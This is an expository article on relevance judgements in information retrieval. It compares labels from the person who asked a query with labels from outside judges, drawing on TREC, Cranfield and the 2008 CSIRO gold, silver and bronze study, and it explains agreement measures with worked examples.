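# Gold-standard and silver-standard relevance judgements: does the person who asked judge answers better than an outside labeller?

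## How search results are judged, and by whom

Information retrieval is the field of computer science that studies how to find the documents in a large collection that meet someone's need for information. Web search is its best-known application. To compare how well search systems work, researchers mostly rely on people who read the results and label whether, or how well, each one answers the query. Researchers call these labels relevance judgements.

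A label may come from the asker, who posed the query, or from an outside labeller, who judges answers to somebody else's question. Askers know what they wanted, but they are hard to recruit, so outside labellers do much of the judging. Retrieval researchers have long argued over how much this substitution harms the quality of the judgements. Developers of language models now face a similar problem when they pay people to choose between two answers to a prompt that those people may not have written.

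### One query through a test collection

Most retrieval experiments use a test collection. As Voorhees explains in *TREC* (2007), it consists of a set of documents, a set of topics, and relevance judgements that record which documents a system should return for each topic. A topic is a test query with any written description of what the asker wants. TREC stands for the Text REtrieval Conference, a series of evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1992.

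Harman prints Topic 168, from the 1994 conference, in *Overview of the Third Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-3)*. Its title is "Financing AMTRAK", and a one-sentence description asks for documents on the federal government's role in paying for the operation of the American passenger railway. The longest part, the narrative, sets out what counts as relevant. A document must deal with the government's responsibility for making AMTRAK economically viable. It may discuss privatisation as an alternative to subsidy. A comparison of AMTRAK's subsidies with those for buses and airlines also qualifies, which few people would guess from the title. Many newer collections have no narrative, as Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, so the judge has only a short query to go on.

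Research groups ran their systems on the topic, over two disks holding about 742,000 records, and sent in ranked lists. No one could have read all the records. Voorhees (2007), in *Overview of TREC 2007*, calculates that judging a million documents for a single topic would take about 4,100 hours, even at the very fast rate of 15 seconds per document. The organisers therefore used pooling. They merged the top documents from each of a number of lists, removed the duplicates and gave a person only what remained. In TREC-3, the top 200 documents from each list could have come to 9,600 per topic. Many were duplicates, so the average pool held 1,946, and the assessors (the people NIST hires to judge) called 196 of those relevant. A random sample of the same size from the two disks would have contained, on average, about 0.5 of those 196 documents.

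Documents outside the pool count as not relevant, although some of them are relevant. Harman reports that when the original judges read new pools for 36 topics from the previous conference, they found an average of 30 more relevant documents per topic (16 per cent). Comparisons between systems can still be valid if the omissions affect all the systems about equally. Voorhees cites a test by Zobel on the TREC-5 collection, in which counting the relevant documents that only one system's list had contributed raised that list's score by 0.5 per cent on average and 3.5 per cent at most. Pools that are shallow for the size of the collection are less reliable, and can favour systems that retrieve the type of document that dominates the pool.

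A single assessor then labels the whole pool for a topic. NIST tells assessors to imagine writing a report on the subject and to mark a document relevant if they would use anything in it, even when ten others contain the same facts. The labels for each topic are therefore one person's opinion, and other researchers may use them to score new systems for years. The passage collection from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track, which Parry and colleagues studied, drew 32 citations at two conferences in 2024 alone.

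Researchers use relevance labels to score a system's results. Precision is the share of the returned documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant documents that the system returned. If a system's first ten results for a topic include seven of the pool's 196 relevant documents, precision at ten is 0.7 and recall is 7/196, or about 0.04. Average precision, a common single-figure measure, is the average of the precision values at the rank of each relevant document, with zero for any that the system missed. Its mean over all topics is mean average precision (MAP). Where labels have grades, researchers often use normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which adds up the grades of the returned documents, with less weight for those further down the list, and divides the sum by the score for the best possible order.

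### Gold, silver and bronze judges

*Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) introduced the terms gold, silver and bronze for judges. Gold judges created the topic and are experts in the task the search serves. Silver judges are experts in the task but did not create the topic. Bronze judges are not experts in the task and did not create the topic.

The gold, silver and bronze labels combine two differences between judges, whether they asked the question and whether they have expertise, into what sounds like a single scale of quality. Gold and silver judges differ, at least on paper, only in whether they asked the question, while silver and bronze judges differ only in expertise. If gold and bronze judges disagree, either difference could be the cause.

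The gold, silver and bronze categories leave out the asker who is not an expert, such as a patient who types in a symptom or a beginner who asks why a program will not run. Such askers are surely very common, and the definitions give no basis for deciding how far to trust their labels.

Later usage of "gold" is looser. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024) treat labels as gold if they come from the person who needed the information, with no test of expertise. They count any disagreement with a gold label as the outside labeller's error, whether that labeller is a person or an LLM labeller (a language model prompted to give the judgement a person would otherwise give). This rule makes sense for choosing labellers, but it cannot show that askers judge better, because it treats the asker as always right. Showing that requires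 a check other than the asker's own labels.

### Real needs and invented ones

The person who asked may be a real searcher, who ran the query because they wanted an answer, or an assessor, who made up a topic for the test and then judged the results. Thomas and colleagues accept gold labels from both but prefer the real searcher, who knows exactly what the query was for.

*NeuCLIRTech* (Lawrie, Mayfield and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how an invented need comes about. The organisers hired 22 graduate students and one postdoctoral researcher, at $25 an hour, to write topics in their own fields for a collection of Chinese scientific abstracts. Each of them wrote a description and a narrative, ran a search and counted the relevant results. If there were too many, they narrowed or dropped the topic, and they could also revise the narrative to fit how they had judged the results. Later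 the same people judged the pooled documents as if they were writing the related-work section of a paper. An abstract earned three points if they would definitely read the paper behind it, one point if they might read it given time, and otherwise nothing. The organisers then removed 16 topics because the assessors had found more than a fifth of the pool valuable, and eight because fewer than three documents were relevant.

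These students asked the questions themselves and knew their subjects, but nobody needed the answers, and the questions had already been changed to suit the collection. Such changes make the topics useful for comparing systems, since a topic that every system finds easy, or that has almost no relevant documents, doesn't help tell them apart. They also mean that the written topic probably matches what the asker wanted more closely than a three-word query typed in a hurry would.

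Outside labellers can also judge results for a real person's need. *Overview of the TREC 2008 Enterprise Track* (Balog, Thomas and colleagues, 2008) describes an evaluation whose topics were emails from the public to CSIRO, Australia's national research organisation. One correspondent wanted to reach the group that had studied selenium as a soil additive to improve the health of sheep. CSIRO had no staff available for judging, so the research groups taking part in the evaluation judged the results instead of the correspondent, using CSIRO's reply to the email as a guide. When organisers take queries from the logs of commercial search engines, the people who typed them are usually unavailable to judge the results too.

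TREC-3 falls somewhere in between. Its assessors built their topics from their own "genuine need for information", as Harman calls it, and with a few exceptions judged the results themselves. Researchers disagree on what to call such people. Saracevic (2008), in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, sorts judges into four kinds: the questioner, a specialist who stands in for the questioner, an information professional, and a "bystander" such as a student hired for the job. He reserves the term "real users" for questioners, whose judgements experimenters use least because they are the hardest to get, and he puts TREC's assessors among the stand-ins. Thomas and colleagues study assessors from a later TREC collection who also judged topics they had supplied, and call their labels gold. The two differ mainly over whether inventing a question is enough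 to make someone its asker.

Researchers can now leave out the person with the information need altogether. In *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026), four language models wrote descriptions of the information needs for three test collections, and language models then judged documents against those descriptions. *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (2026) proposes a milder change, dividing each new pool between human assessors and a model.

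### Measuring agreement

Three numbers recur whenever researchers compare judges. Overlap and Cohen's kappa compare labels. Kendall's tau compares the rankings of systems that the labels produce.

Take ten imaginary documents from the AMTRAK pool. The asker judges by the full narrative, and an outside labeller has seen only the title.

| Documents | Asker | Outside labeller |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3: federal subsidies to AMTRAK | relevant | relevant |
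| 4: bus and airline subsidies, compared with AMTRAK's | relevant | not relevant |
| 5, 6: private bank loans to AMTRAK | not relevant | relevant |
| 7, 8, 9, 10: timetables and accidents | not relevant | not relevant |

Overlap is the number of documents that all judges call relevant, divided by the number that at least one judge calls relevant. Both judges accept documents 1 to 3, and only one judge accepts each of documents 4 to 6, so overlap is 3/6, or 0.5.

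The two judges give the same label to seven documents out of ten, a raw agreement of 0.7. Some of that would happen by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each judge kept their own number of "relevant" labels but assigned them at random. The asker accepts four documents in ten and the outside labeller accepts five. By chance, both would accept a document with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and both would reject it with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so $p_e$ is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Kappa is then (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

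The correction matters because most documents in a pool are irrelevant and easy to reject. Harman reports that two judges agreed about 80 per cent of the time in a test after TREC-2. A labeller who rejected every document in the average TREC-2 pool for new topics would have agreed with the official assessor 81 per cent of the time, because only 19 per cent of the documents were relevant. Kappa only partly solves this problem. If 90 documents about gardening are added to the example and both judges reject them all, raw agreement rises to 0.97 and kappa to 0.65, while overlap stays at 0.5. Kappas from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless the mix of documents was similar.

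Now let four systems each return four of the ten documents, and score them by precision.

| System | Documents returned | Precision, asker's labels | Precision, outside labeller's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| C | 1, 2, 7, 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D | 1, 7, 8, 9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Suppose the asker's labels rank four systems A, B, C, D, and the outside labeller's rank them B, A, C, D. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Of the six pairs here, five are in the same order and one, A and B, is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed ones give −1.

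The judges can therefore disagree on half of the documents that either of them accepts and still rank most pairs of systems the same way. Here, however, the one pair they rank differently is the top two, so they disagree about which system is best. Tau would also be 0.67 if C and D had swapped instead. With 50 systems there are 1,225 pairs, so a single swap at the top would leave tau at 0.998.

### From relevance labels to preference labels

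A relevance judgement deals with one document at a time, but a judge can also say which of two documents is better. Thomas and colleagues test their LLM labeller partly on whether it puts pairs of documents in the same order as the human assessor did. A preference label is the equivalent for language models. It records which of two answers to the same prompt a judge prefers. Developers use large numbers of these labels to train a reward model to give higher scores to the kind of answer that judges chose. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

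Overlap has no obvious counterpart for preference labels, since they don't record whether either answer is good. Kappa can be calculated in the same way as before. If each judge picks the first answer half the time, chance agreement is 0.5, and two judges who agree on 70 per cent of pairs have a kappa of 0.4, the same as the two readers of the AMTRAK documents.

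## From the first retrieval tests to the names gold, silver and bronze

The first recorded test of retrieval systems collapsed because the judges could not agree. Saracevic describes the test, drawing on a 1956 article by Gull. It compared two organisations' rival methods of indexing technical documents. The Armed Services Technical Information Agency, a US military body, used subject headings, while a company called Documentation Inc. used "uniterms", single index terms that a searcher could combine. Each group indexed the same 15,000 documents, searched them for the same 98 requests, and decided for itself which of the retrieved documents were relevant.

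The two sets of judgements had little in common. Each group then looked at the documents that the other had accepted and agreed with some of those choices, but the final rate of agreement was only 30.9 per cent, and the test went no further. Both groups had a method to defend, which probably made agreement harder. Neither had any obvious authority to decide what the requests meant, and in Saracevic's account, whoever had made the requests took no part in the judging.

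According to Saracevic, later experimenters concluded that they should never use more than one judge to set the standard for a question. This avoided disagreements without resolving them, because one judge's labels can look consistent however odd the judge's opinions are. The choice of judge also matters more when there is only one, and experimenters after Gull chose their judges in very different ways.

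### Source documents and authors at Cranfield

Cyril Cleverdon ran the next important tests at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, and discussed the failure of Gull's test at some length in his reports. His first series, Cranfield I, needed almost no relevance judgements. Several hundred people in 58 organisations, mainly in England and America, wrote questions, each based on one document in the collection. A search succeeded if it found that document. Cleverdon compared four indexing methods this way and found that they performed about equally well.

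Using a source document as the standard leaves little room for dispute, because the questioner has fixed the right answer before the search begins. But a question written to fit a document is unusual, since people usually search for documents they don't have. The searches also found other documents, and someone had to decide whether those answered the question too. Saracevic presumes that the project's own staff did this. Later tests stopped using the source document as the standard.

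For Cranfield II, in the 1960s, Cleverdon asked researchers who had recently published aeronautics papers for the problem that had led to their research and for other questions that had come up during the work. The researchers then judged a set of references for relevance to those questions. They were specialists asking about their own research, so they fit the later definition of gold judges, and Sakai, Tao and colleagues classify them that way in *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*.

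Even so, students did some of the prescreening, so an author might never have seen a relevant document that a student had rejected. The authors also judged after finishing their research, so they had to say with hindsight what would have been useful. Swanson and other critics argued that the way Cleverdon obtained the judgements had influenced his results. Cleverdon later had three specialists judge 42 of the questions again, and the ranking of the indexing methods barely changed.

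Cleverdon's team shared the collection and its labels with other researchers, who used them for years. One was Gerard Salton, whose SMART experiments were among the best-known retrieval tests before TREC. A few aeronautics researchers' opinions of some references were thus treated as the right answers when testing later systems.

### Real requests, judged by the people who made them

Wilfrid Lancaster, who had been on the Cranfield team, went much further in using real askers. In 1969 he published an evaluation of MEDLARS, the US National Library of Medicine's computerised search service, which then held about 800,000 citations and later became Medline. Over twelve months, users who had agreed to take part sent in 299 ordinary requests. Each user judged the relevance of a random sample of 25 to 30 of the articles the search retrieved. To estimate recall as well as precision, Lancaster also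 gave them articles from outside MEDLARS. Precision averaged 50 per cent and recall 58 per cent, although some searches did well on both and others had very low recall.

He then tried to explain each failure, covering 797 relevant articles that the searches had missed and 3,038 irrelevant ones they had retrieved. For each article, he compared the full text, its index terms, the written request, the search formulation, and the form on which the requester had explained why an article was "of no value". Inadequate interaction between the user and the system contributed to 25 per cent of the missed articles and accounted for 17 per cent of the irrelevant ones. This category presumably includes requests that didn't convey what the person wanted.

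An outside labeller would have struggled to find failures of that kind. If a doctor words a request badly, the searcher may misread it and retrieve articles on the wrong question. A labeller who has only the written request may well misread it in the same way and approve results that only the doctor could recognise as wrong.

A later study shows a limit to what askers can judge. In 1985 Blair and Maron published a test of STAIRS, IBM's full-text search system, on about 40,000 documents from a large corporate lawsuit. Two defence lawyers made 51 requests for information. For each request, paralegals searched until the lawyers said they had enough to defend the case on that point. The lawyers also judged the results and samples of documents that the searches had not returned. By the lawyers' own labels, precision was 79 per cent but recall was only 20 per cent.

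The lawyers were probably better placed than anyone to judge whether a given document would help their defence. Yet they ended the search when it had found about one relevant document in five. They may have been right about what the defence needed, but their satisfaction was a poor guide to how much was missing. Salton disputed Blair and Maron's conclusion on the grounds that recall at that level was typical of working systems and rather good, not that the lawyers had judged badly.

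According to Saracevic, nobody has repeated this kind of failure analysis since, mostly because it is complicated and slow and a computer can't do it.

### Four sources of judgement

Saracevic complains that reports of retrieval tests often leave the origin of their judgements "shrouded in mystery", or credit them to a vague group such as "judges" or "students". To sort out what the experimenters did, he divides judges into four kinds: questioners, specialists who stand in for them, information professionals and bystanders. Several of the famous tests used more than one kind.

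| Test | Who posed the questions | Who judged | Saracevic's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cranfield I | People working from a source document | Nobody for the source document; probably project staff for the rest | Specialists and information professionals |
| Cranfield II | Authors of research papers | The authors, after some prescreening by students | Questioners, specialists and bystanders |
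| MEDLARS | Users of the service | The same users | Questioners |
| SMART, one collection | Eight students or librarians | The same eight people | Specialists and information professionals |
| TREC | Assessors | The same assessors | Specialists |

The SMART collection in the table came from a 1968 experiment by Lesk and Salton. Eight people posed 48 queries to a collection of 1,268 abstracts in library science and judged the abstracts against their own queries. Saracevic does not list SMART or TREC among the tests that used questioners, even though the judges in both had asked the questions themselves. This is probably because he thinks relevance judgements should come as close as possible to real life, and these people asked their questions for the sake of an experiment.

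Saracevic's four kinds of judge don't match gold, silver and bronze exactly. His questioner needn't be an expert, so that category can include patients and beginners, whom the later terms leave out. His specialists correspond roughly to silver judges. Bronze covers most of the other two kinds, so an experienced professional librarian and a temporarily hired student can both count as bronze.

### TREC makes the topic's author the judge

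TREC kept to one judge per topic. Since TREC-3, the person who constructed a topic for its main search task has also judged the documents for it, according to the TREC-8 overview that Sakai and colleagues quote. The assessor can then settle borderline cases by remembering what they meant by the topic.

Saracevic knows the rule and describes the TREC assessor as the author of the topic. He calls such assessors surrogates and Thomas and colleagues call them gold, but they agree on what the assessors did. They disagree about why the asker's judgement matters. Thomas and colleagues want labels that match the intention behind a query, which an assessor who wrote the topic knows directly. Saracevic wants labels that predict whether a system would help somebody with a real problem, and an assessor with an invented topic has to imagine that person. A developer can safely treat TREC's assessors as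 gold when checking whether outside labellers have understood a topic, but it is less safe to conclude from the assessors' labels that real searchers would be satisfied.

Some TREC topics are even further from the assessors' own needs. The organisers of the 2009 Web track developed their topics from a search engine's query log. Sakai and colleagues point out that the information needs behind these topics were probably not those of the NIST assessors, even if the assessors created the topics.

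Voorhees tested how much TREC's results would change if someone other than the topic's author judged relevance. She had other people rejudge documents for topics from two TREC collections. They often disagreed with the author, but the ranking of systems stayed fairly stable. Her comparison did not separate the effect of having written the topic from that of expertise.

### Separating the asker from the expert

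Researchers had been comparing judges of different backgrounds since the 1960s. In a 1967 study by Rees and Schultz, which Saracevic summarises, 153 people judged 16 documents for their relevance to three stages of a real research project on diabetes. Agreement within groups was highest among medical researchers (58 per cent) and lowest among medical librarians who did not do searches (40 per cent), with medical students at 50 per cent. Expertise seems to have brought people's judgements closer together, but people with the same training can also make the same mistakes, and the experiment could not show whether the judges agreed because they were right or because they shared an error.

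In Janes (1994), students and librarians rejudged documents already judged by the users who had asked, 20 for each of two topics. They agreed with the users' ratings 57 per cent of the time for one topic and 72 per cent for the other. These figures are too far apart for either to be much use as a general estimate of how often outsiders agree with users.

A collection on cystic fibrosis that Shaw and colleagues described in 1991 came closest to the later division into three classes. It had 1,239 documents and 100 queries, with four sets of judgements. One set came from the query's author, a researcher on the subject, and the others came from nine other researchers, four postdoctoral fellows and a medical bibliographer. Overall agreement between the sets was 40 per cent. Comparing the author with the other researchers comes close to isolating the effect of having asked the question, since all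 of them knew the field. But the overall figure combines that comparison with the others.

These percentages can't be compared to show which judges did best because, as Saracevic warns, the studies used different measures and methods. He also warns that his own generalisations from them are hypotheses. The most relevant here is that experts tend to be more consistent and stricter than people with less expertise, who accept more documents as relevant.

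### The 2008 comparison

Bailey and colleagues asked in the title of their 2008 paper whether judges are exchangeable and whether it matters. They used TREC's 2007 enterprise track, an evaluation of search within an organisation. According to NIST's *Overview* of the track, it aimed to reflect the experience of real users by having members of the organisation help to develop the topics while doing their work. The organisation was CSIRO, the Australian research body whose enquiries desk supplied the topics for the following year's track. The collection contained 370,715 documents from CSIRO's public websites.

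In 2007 the users were CSIRO's science communicators, whose job includes reading and writing the organisation's public web pages. Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2007), who introduced the collection, explain that they tied both the topics and the judgements to these employees. A communicator might need to write an overview page on a subject such as genetic modification, and the system had to find the key pages on it. This is a narrower task than finding every page that mentions the subject, because a page could be accurate and on topic but still be no use to someone writing an overview for the public.

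In this setting, gold and silver judges both knew the science communicator's task. Bronze judges came from the research groups taking part in TREC and knew a lot about search engines but not about communicating CSIRO's science. Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues (2016), in *Assessors Agreement*, describe the bronze labels as crowdsourced, which seems to be a mistake. Balog and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the comparison, call the bronze judges participant judges.

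The comparison covers only 33 of the track's 50 topics. Goldberg, Trotman and colleagues (2018) note in *Further Insights on Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments* that all 50 topics had bronze labels but only 33 had gold labels, and suggest that cost may have been the reason. If so, the comparison was limited by the same shortage of gold judges that made it worth doing.

Bailey and colleagues first compared the labels themselves and found low agreement between all three classes. According to Palotti and colleagues, the comparison used Cohen's kappa and conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the chance that one judge accepts a document given that another has accepted it. Unlike kappa, it can change when the two judges are swapped. In the AMTRAK example, the asker accepted four documents and the outside labeller accepted five, with three in common. The outside labeller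 accepted 3/4 of the asker's relevant documents, while the asker accepted only 3/5 of the outside labeller's. This gap shows that one judge is more generous than the other, which a single agreement figure does not show.

They then scored the systems with each class's labels and compared the rankings. They used infAP and infNDCG, which estimate average precision and nDCG when judges have labelled only a sample of the pool. Palotti and colleagues give the values of Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, two rankings put a fraction (1 − tau)/2 of the pairs of systems in opposite orders.

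| Rankings compared | Tau, infAP | Tau, infNDCG | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and silver | 0.96 | 0.94 | 2 to 3 per cent |
| Gold and bronze | 0.73 | 0.66 | about 14 to 17 per cent |

Replacing the asker with another expert in the task reversed the order of at most about one pair of systems in 33. Replacing the asker with a non-expert outsider reversed about one in six or seven. Gold and silver judges differ only in whether they created the topic, so having asked the question seems to have made little difference to the rankings here. Most of the change in rankings came from using judges who didn't know the task. Gold and silver judges often disagreed about the documents, but their disagreements apparently affected all the systems in roughly the same way.

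A tau of 0.66 or 0.73 is also less reassuring than it may sound, because even poor labels can apparently produce a fairly high tau. Palotti and colleagues randomly labelled the documents in a collection of health queries 1,000 times and compared the resulting system rankings with those from paid medical students' labels. The average tau was 0.60 for mean average precision and 0.42 for precision at ten. Zero is therefore the wrong baseline, at least on some measures. These figures come from different systems and documents, so they don't show how much better than chance the bronze judges at CSIRO did.

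### Two versions of the conclusion

The 2008 paper has two abstracts online, with different conclusions about bronze judges. In the abstract on NIST's website, Bailey and colleagues call test collections "somewhat robust" to a change of judge and say that bronze judges "may be able to substitute" for the experts, with some caution about how systems compare. In the abstract on Microsoft's website, they call collections "not completely robust" when judges differ widely in expertise, and say that bronze judges "may not be able to substitute", because the relative performance of the systems changes. In both versions, they describe the differences in scores and rankings as consistent but small, and prefer gold judges.

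The NIST version is probably an earlier draft. When Sakai and colleagues cite the paper, they give the more negative conclusion and quote its explanation that bronze judges suffered from "unfamiliarity with task and topic context". That conclusion also fits the taus better. If one in six pairs of systems changes order, a researcher who wants to know whether a new system beats an old one has good reason to worry.

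Neither version can support the claim that gold judges were more accurate. The study measured agreement between classes of judge, and tau is the same whichever ranking comes first. Tau could also have been 0.73 if the gold judges had been careless and the bronze judges excellent. The preference for gold assumes that the person who set the task knows best what would serve it. That is plausible for a communicator planning a web page, but testing it would take an outside measure, such as whether the pages gold judges picked led to better overviews than the pages bronze judges picked.

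Unlike the bronze judges, CSIRO's communicators worked for the organisation whose pages they were judging, a difference the three labels don't reflect. They presumably knew which pages were official, out of date, or meant for other scientists. An expert science communicator from another institute would have known the task but not the organisation. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap between gold and bronze came from professional skill and how much from working at CSIRO.

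### Giving outsiders more context

The organisers of the enterprise track acted on the result the next year, when participants did all the judging. According to Balog and colleagues, the 2007 data had shown that participants needed extra help to make judgements comparable with those of CSIRO "insiders". Judges got the original email, CSIRO's reply and links to any CSIRO pages mentioned in the reply. They could also search the web to learn about the subject before judging.

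Participants judged 67 of the 77 topics. A second group judged 43 of these, and a third group judged ten. Balog and colleagues made alternative sets of labels from the later groups' judgements and ranked the systems again. Tau was 0.92 between the official ranking and each alternative, and 0.98 between the two alternatives. Much of this agreement came from labels the sets shared, which weakens it as evidence in favour of outside labellers. Where a topic had no second judge, the alternative set reused the first judge's labels, and the two alternatives could differ on at most ten topics.

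No insider judged the 2008 results either, so although the experiment shows that one group of well-briefed outsiders could replace another without much effect on the rankings, it can't show whether the briefing had brought their judgements closer to those of CSIRO's staff. The tau of 0.92 had a very wide 95 per cent confidence interval, from 0.65 to 0.98. The taus from the year before may be similarly uncertain, and the gap between silver and bronze judges would be more convincing if someone had found it again in another organisation.

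### Who counts as gold now

The names caught on, but researchers have used them for different things. Sakai and colleagues call anyone who created the topic a gold assessor, with no requirement of expertise, and filled that role themselves for a web search collection with 10,333 pairs of topics and documents. In their study of health queries, Palotti and colleagues use medical knowledge as the basis for gold labels, even though the judges were not the people who wrote the queries. Twelve people wrote them after seeing pictures or videos of medical conditions, as if they were members of the public looking up their own symptoms. Medical students, paid 20 euros an hour, then judged the results, and the analysis treats their labels as the gold standard. Under the 2008 definitions, the students would be silver at best because they had not written the queries.

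Goldberg and colleagues at the online marketplace eBay use "gold" for scarce, highly accurate judges and "bronze" for cheap, less accurate ones. They leave out "silver" because they see no obvious place for it in their work. In this usage, a gold judge is a better labeller, whether or not they typed the query. "Agreement with gold" in a study may therefore mean agreement with the asker, an expert, or a more careful member of staff.

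TREC itself no longer always has the topic's author as judge. Sakai and colleagues do not count the assessors as gold in the 2017 Common Core track, which updated topics from 2004, or in the 2021 Deep Learning track, which drew on an existing set of search queries. Reusing old queries means the organisers don't have to find people with questions. Sakai and colleagues write that researchers "usually make do with Bronze assessors" for practical reasons.

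Some work on searching across languages still follows the older rule. TREC's NeuCLIR track, in which English queries retrieve documents in other languages, has had assessors judge topics they created. The graduate students who built the related NeuCLIRTech collection did the same in their own scientific fields. The students meet both conditions for gold, but Saracevic would presumably still class them with the specialists who stand in for a user.

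## What the asker knows and the outside labeller must guess

Bailey and colleagues attributed the bronze judges' different ranking of systems to unfamiliarity with the task and the context. "Context" covers several things that the asker knows but the query leaves out. Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, mention two of them, background knowledge and an idea of what kind of page would be good enough. Outside labellers have to guess these things. If several outsiders judge the same document, some of their wrong guesses cancel out, but others remain no matter how many people judge.

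### One query with two meanings

The judges who worked for Parry and colleagues had trouble with the query "dog day afternoon meaning", because the person who typed it might have wanted an explanation of the phrase or of the film *Dog Day Afternoon*.

Suppose that 60 per cent of the people who type this query mean the film (an invented figure), and take a page that explains the film and is no help with the phrase. Let p be the share of askers with this query who would call the page relevant, so p is 0.6. An outside labeller who sees only the query and the page can't tell one asker from another. The best policy is to give the answer that most askers would give, which sets a ceiling:

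$$\text{highest possible rate of agreement with the asker} = \max(p,\ 1-p)$$

The ceiling here is 60 per cent. For a page about gardening, which almost nobody with this query wants, p is close to 0 and the ceiling is close to 100 per cent. The ceiling is lowest, at 50 per cent, when askers divide evenly.

Outsiders will usually do worse than the ceiling because they don't know p. Suppose they guess in the same proportion as askers, so that 60 per cent of them assume the film. The asker and one outsider both have the film in mind with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and both have the phrase in mind with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they agree 52 per cent of the time. Two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree just as often, so Cohen's kappa for this page, taken over many askers, would be zero even though every labeller had read it carefully.

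A majority vote among five outsiders helps a little. The majority assumes the film with probability 0.68, so the vote matches the asker with probability 0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.32, or about 0.54.

| Outsiders voting | Chance that the majority assumes the film | Agreement with the asker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 5 | 68% | 54% |
| 25 | 85% | 57% |
| No limit | approaches 100% | approaches 60% |

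However many outsiders vote, they cannot be right more than 60 per cent of the time. A single outsider who always chose the more common meaning would do as well as an unlimited number of voters.

Voting can also reduce agreement with the asker. Parry and colleagues report that judges from outside the United States generally found American topics difficult. If only 40 per cent of the outsiders assumed the film, a single outsider would agree with the asker 48 per cent of the time, a majority of five 46 per cent, and the majority of a very large group 40 per cent. As the group grew, the majority would more often choose the less common meaning, and the labels would look more reliable.

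### Noise and bias in real labels

Collecting more labels removes some errors, called noise, and leaves others, called bias. In the first version of the film example, a single outsider disagrees with the asker 48 per cent of the time, of which 8 percentage points are noise and 40 are bias. "Bias" here doesn't imply prejudice or carelessness, because an outsider can make the most sensible guess about askers in general and still be wrong about this one.

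An experiment at the University of Sheffield gives a rough idea of how much of each there is in practice. Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics*, asked 20 people, mostly staff and students, to describe two searches they had recently made or were about to make. One search had to be closed, with a single likely answer, such as the completion date of the original Vienna State Opera House. The other had to be open, such as what led to the recession that began in 2008. The askers then judged 15 web pages for each of their searches. For 16 of the searches, five other participants judged the same pages, using the asker's written description of what they wanted.

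A single outsider gave the same label as the asker 79 per cent of the time (84 per cent for closed searches and 75 per cent for open ones). The majority of five outsiders also matched the asker 79 per cent of the time. If each outsider had an independent 21 per cent chance of mislabelling any page, the majority would have matched the asker about 93 per cent of the time, and all five would have matched on 31 per cent of pages. In fact, all five matched on 49 per cent. The outsiders apparently made their errors on the same pages, so a vote couldn't remove them.

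Some of the remaining 21 per cent may come from askers' mistakes. If an asker presses the wrong button or misreads a page, the outsiders will disagree with the label no matter how many of them there are, and the error will look like bias on the outsiders' part. Separating the two would require askers to judge the same pages again later, but in this experiment they judged them only once.

Outside labellers can agree with each other and still misjudge what askers want. Five people who know the film but have never heard the phrase will agree perfectly with each other about the query "dog day afternoon meaning", and with only 60 per cent of askers. High agreement between labellers shows that their labels have little noise, but the labels could still have a lot of bias.

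### What the answer is for, and what the asker has already read

Two people can agree on what every word of a query means and still disagree about what would answer it. Parry and colleagues had their judges write down the need they imagined behind each query. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one judge imagined a sibling of someone with cerebral palsy who wanted to know what to expect. Another judge, who rejected nearly everything, imagined a reader who already knew the medical terms and needed only the connection between the two conditions.

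The Sheffield participants ran into this problem even with written descriptions to work from. "Sometimes I found it really hard to work out what they wanted," one told Wakeling and colleagues, who interviewed participants while they watched recordings of their own sessions. Some didn't know whether a blog or an opinion piece should count. One accepted a page that lacked the film release dates the description asked for, because the rest seemed likely to help the person searching. Whether that was a mistake depends on why the asker wanted the dates.

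A description may also become less clear as the labeller reads. Chouldechova and Mease cite an experiment by Law and colleagues in which some labellers chose queries from a list and others were randomly assigned the same queries. Those who chose their queries were less likely to revise their interpretation after judging the pages. An outsider who reinterprets the query halfway through a set of pages has judged the two halves for different imagined askers.

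Askers sometimes had the opposite difficulty. One wondered whether to judge as "me and knowing what I was looking for" or as a participant following the description. An asker who follows the description is doing the same task as an outside labeller, so the two will agree more often even if the outsider understands the original need no better. The 79 per cent may therefore overstate how well the outsiders worked out what the askers wanted.

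Askers also know what they have already read. Several had looked at pages on the subject before the experiment, and they considered whether a page told them anything new when they judged it. Outsiders had no way to do this. NIST avoids the problem by telling its assessors to ignore repetition. This makes the labels easier for someone else to reproduce, but they can't show that a page was useless to an asker who had already read the same information elsewhere.

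### Knowledge of the subject

An outsider who understands the request may not understand the document. *How evaluator domain expertise affects search result relevance judgments* (Kinney, Huffman and Zhai, 2008) compared experts with "generalist" labellers on queries about computer programming and biomedicine. The generalists gave shallower and less accurate ratings. They disagreed significantly more often than the experts about what the queries meant, and they often seemed to give up and look for the query's keywords on the page.

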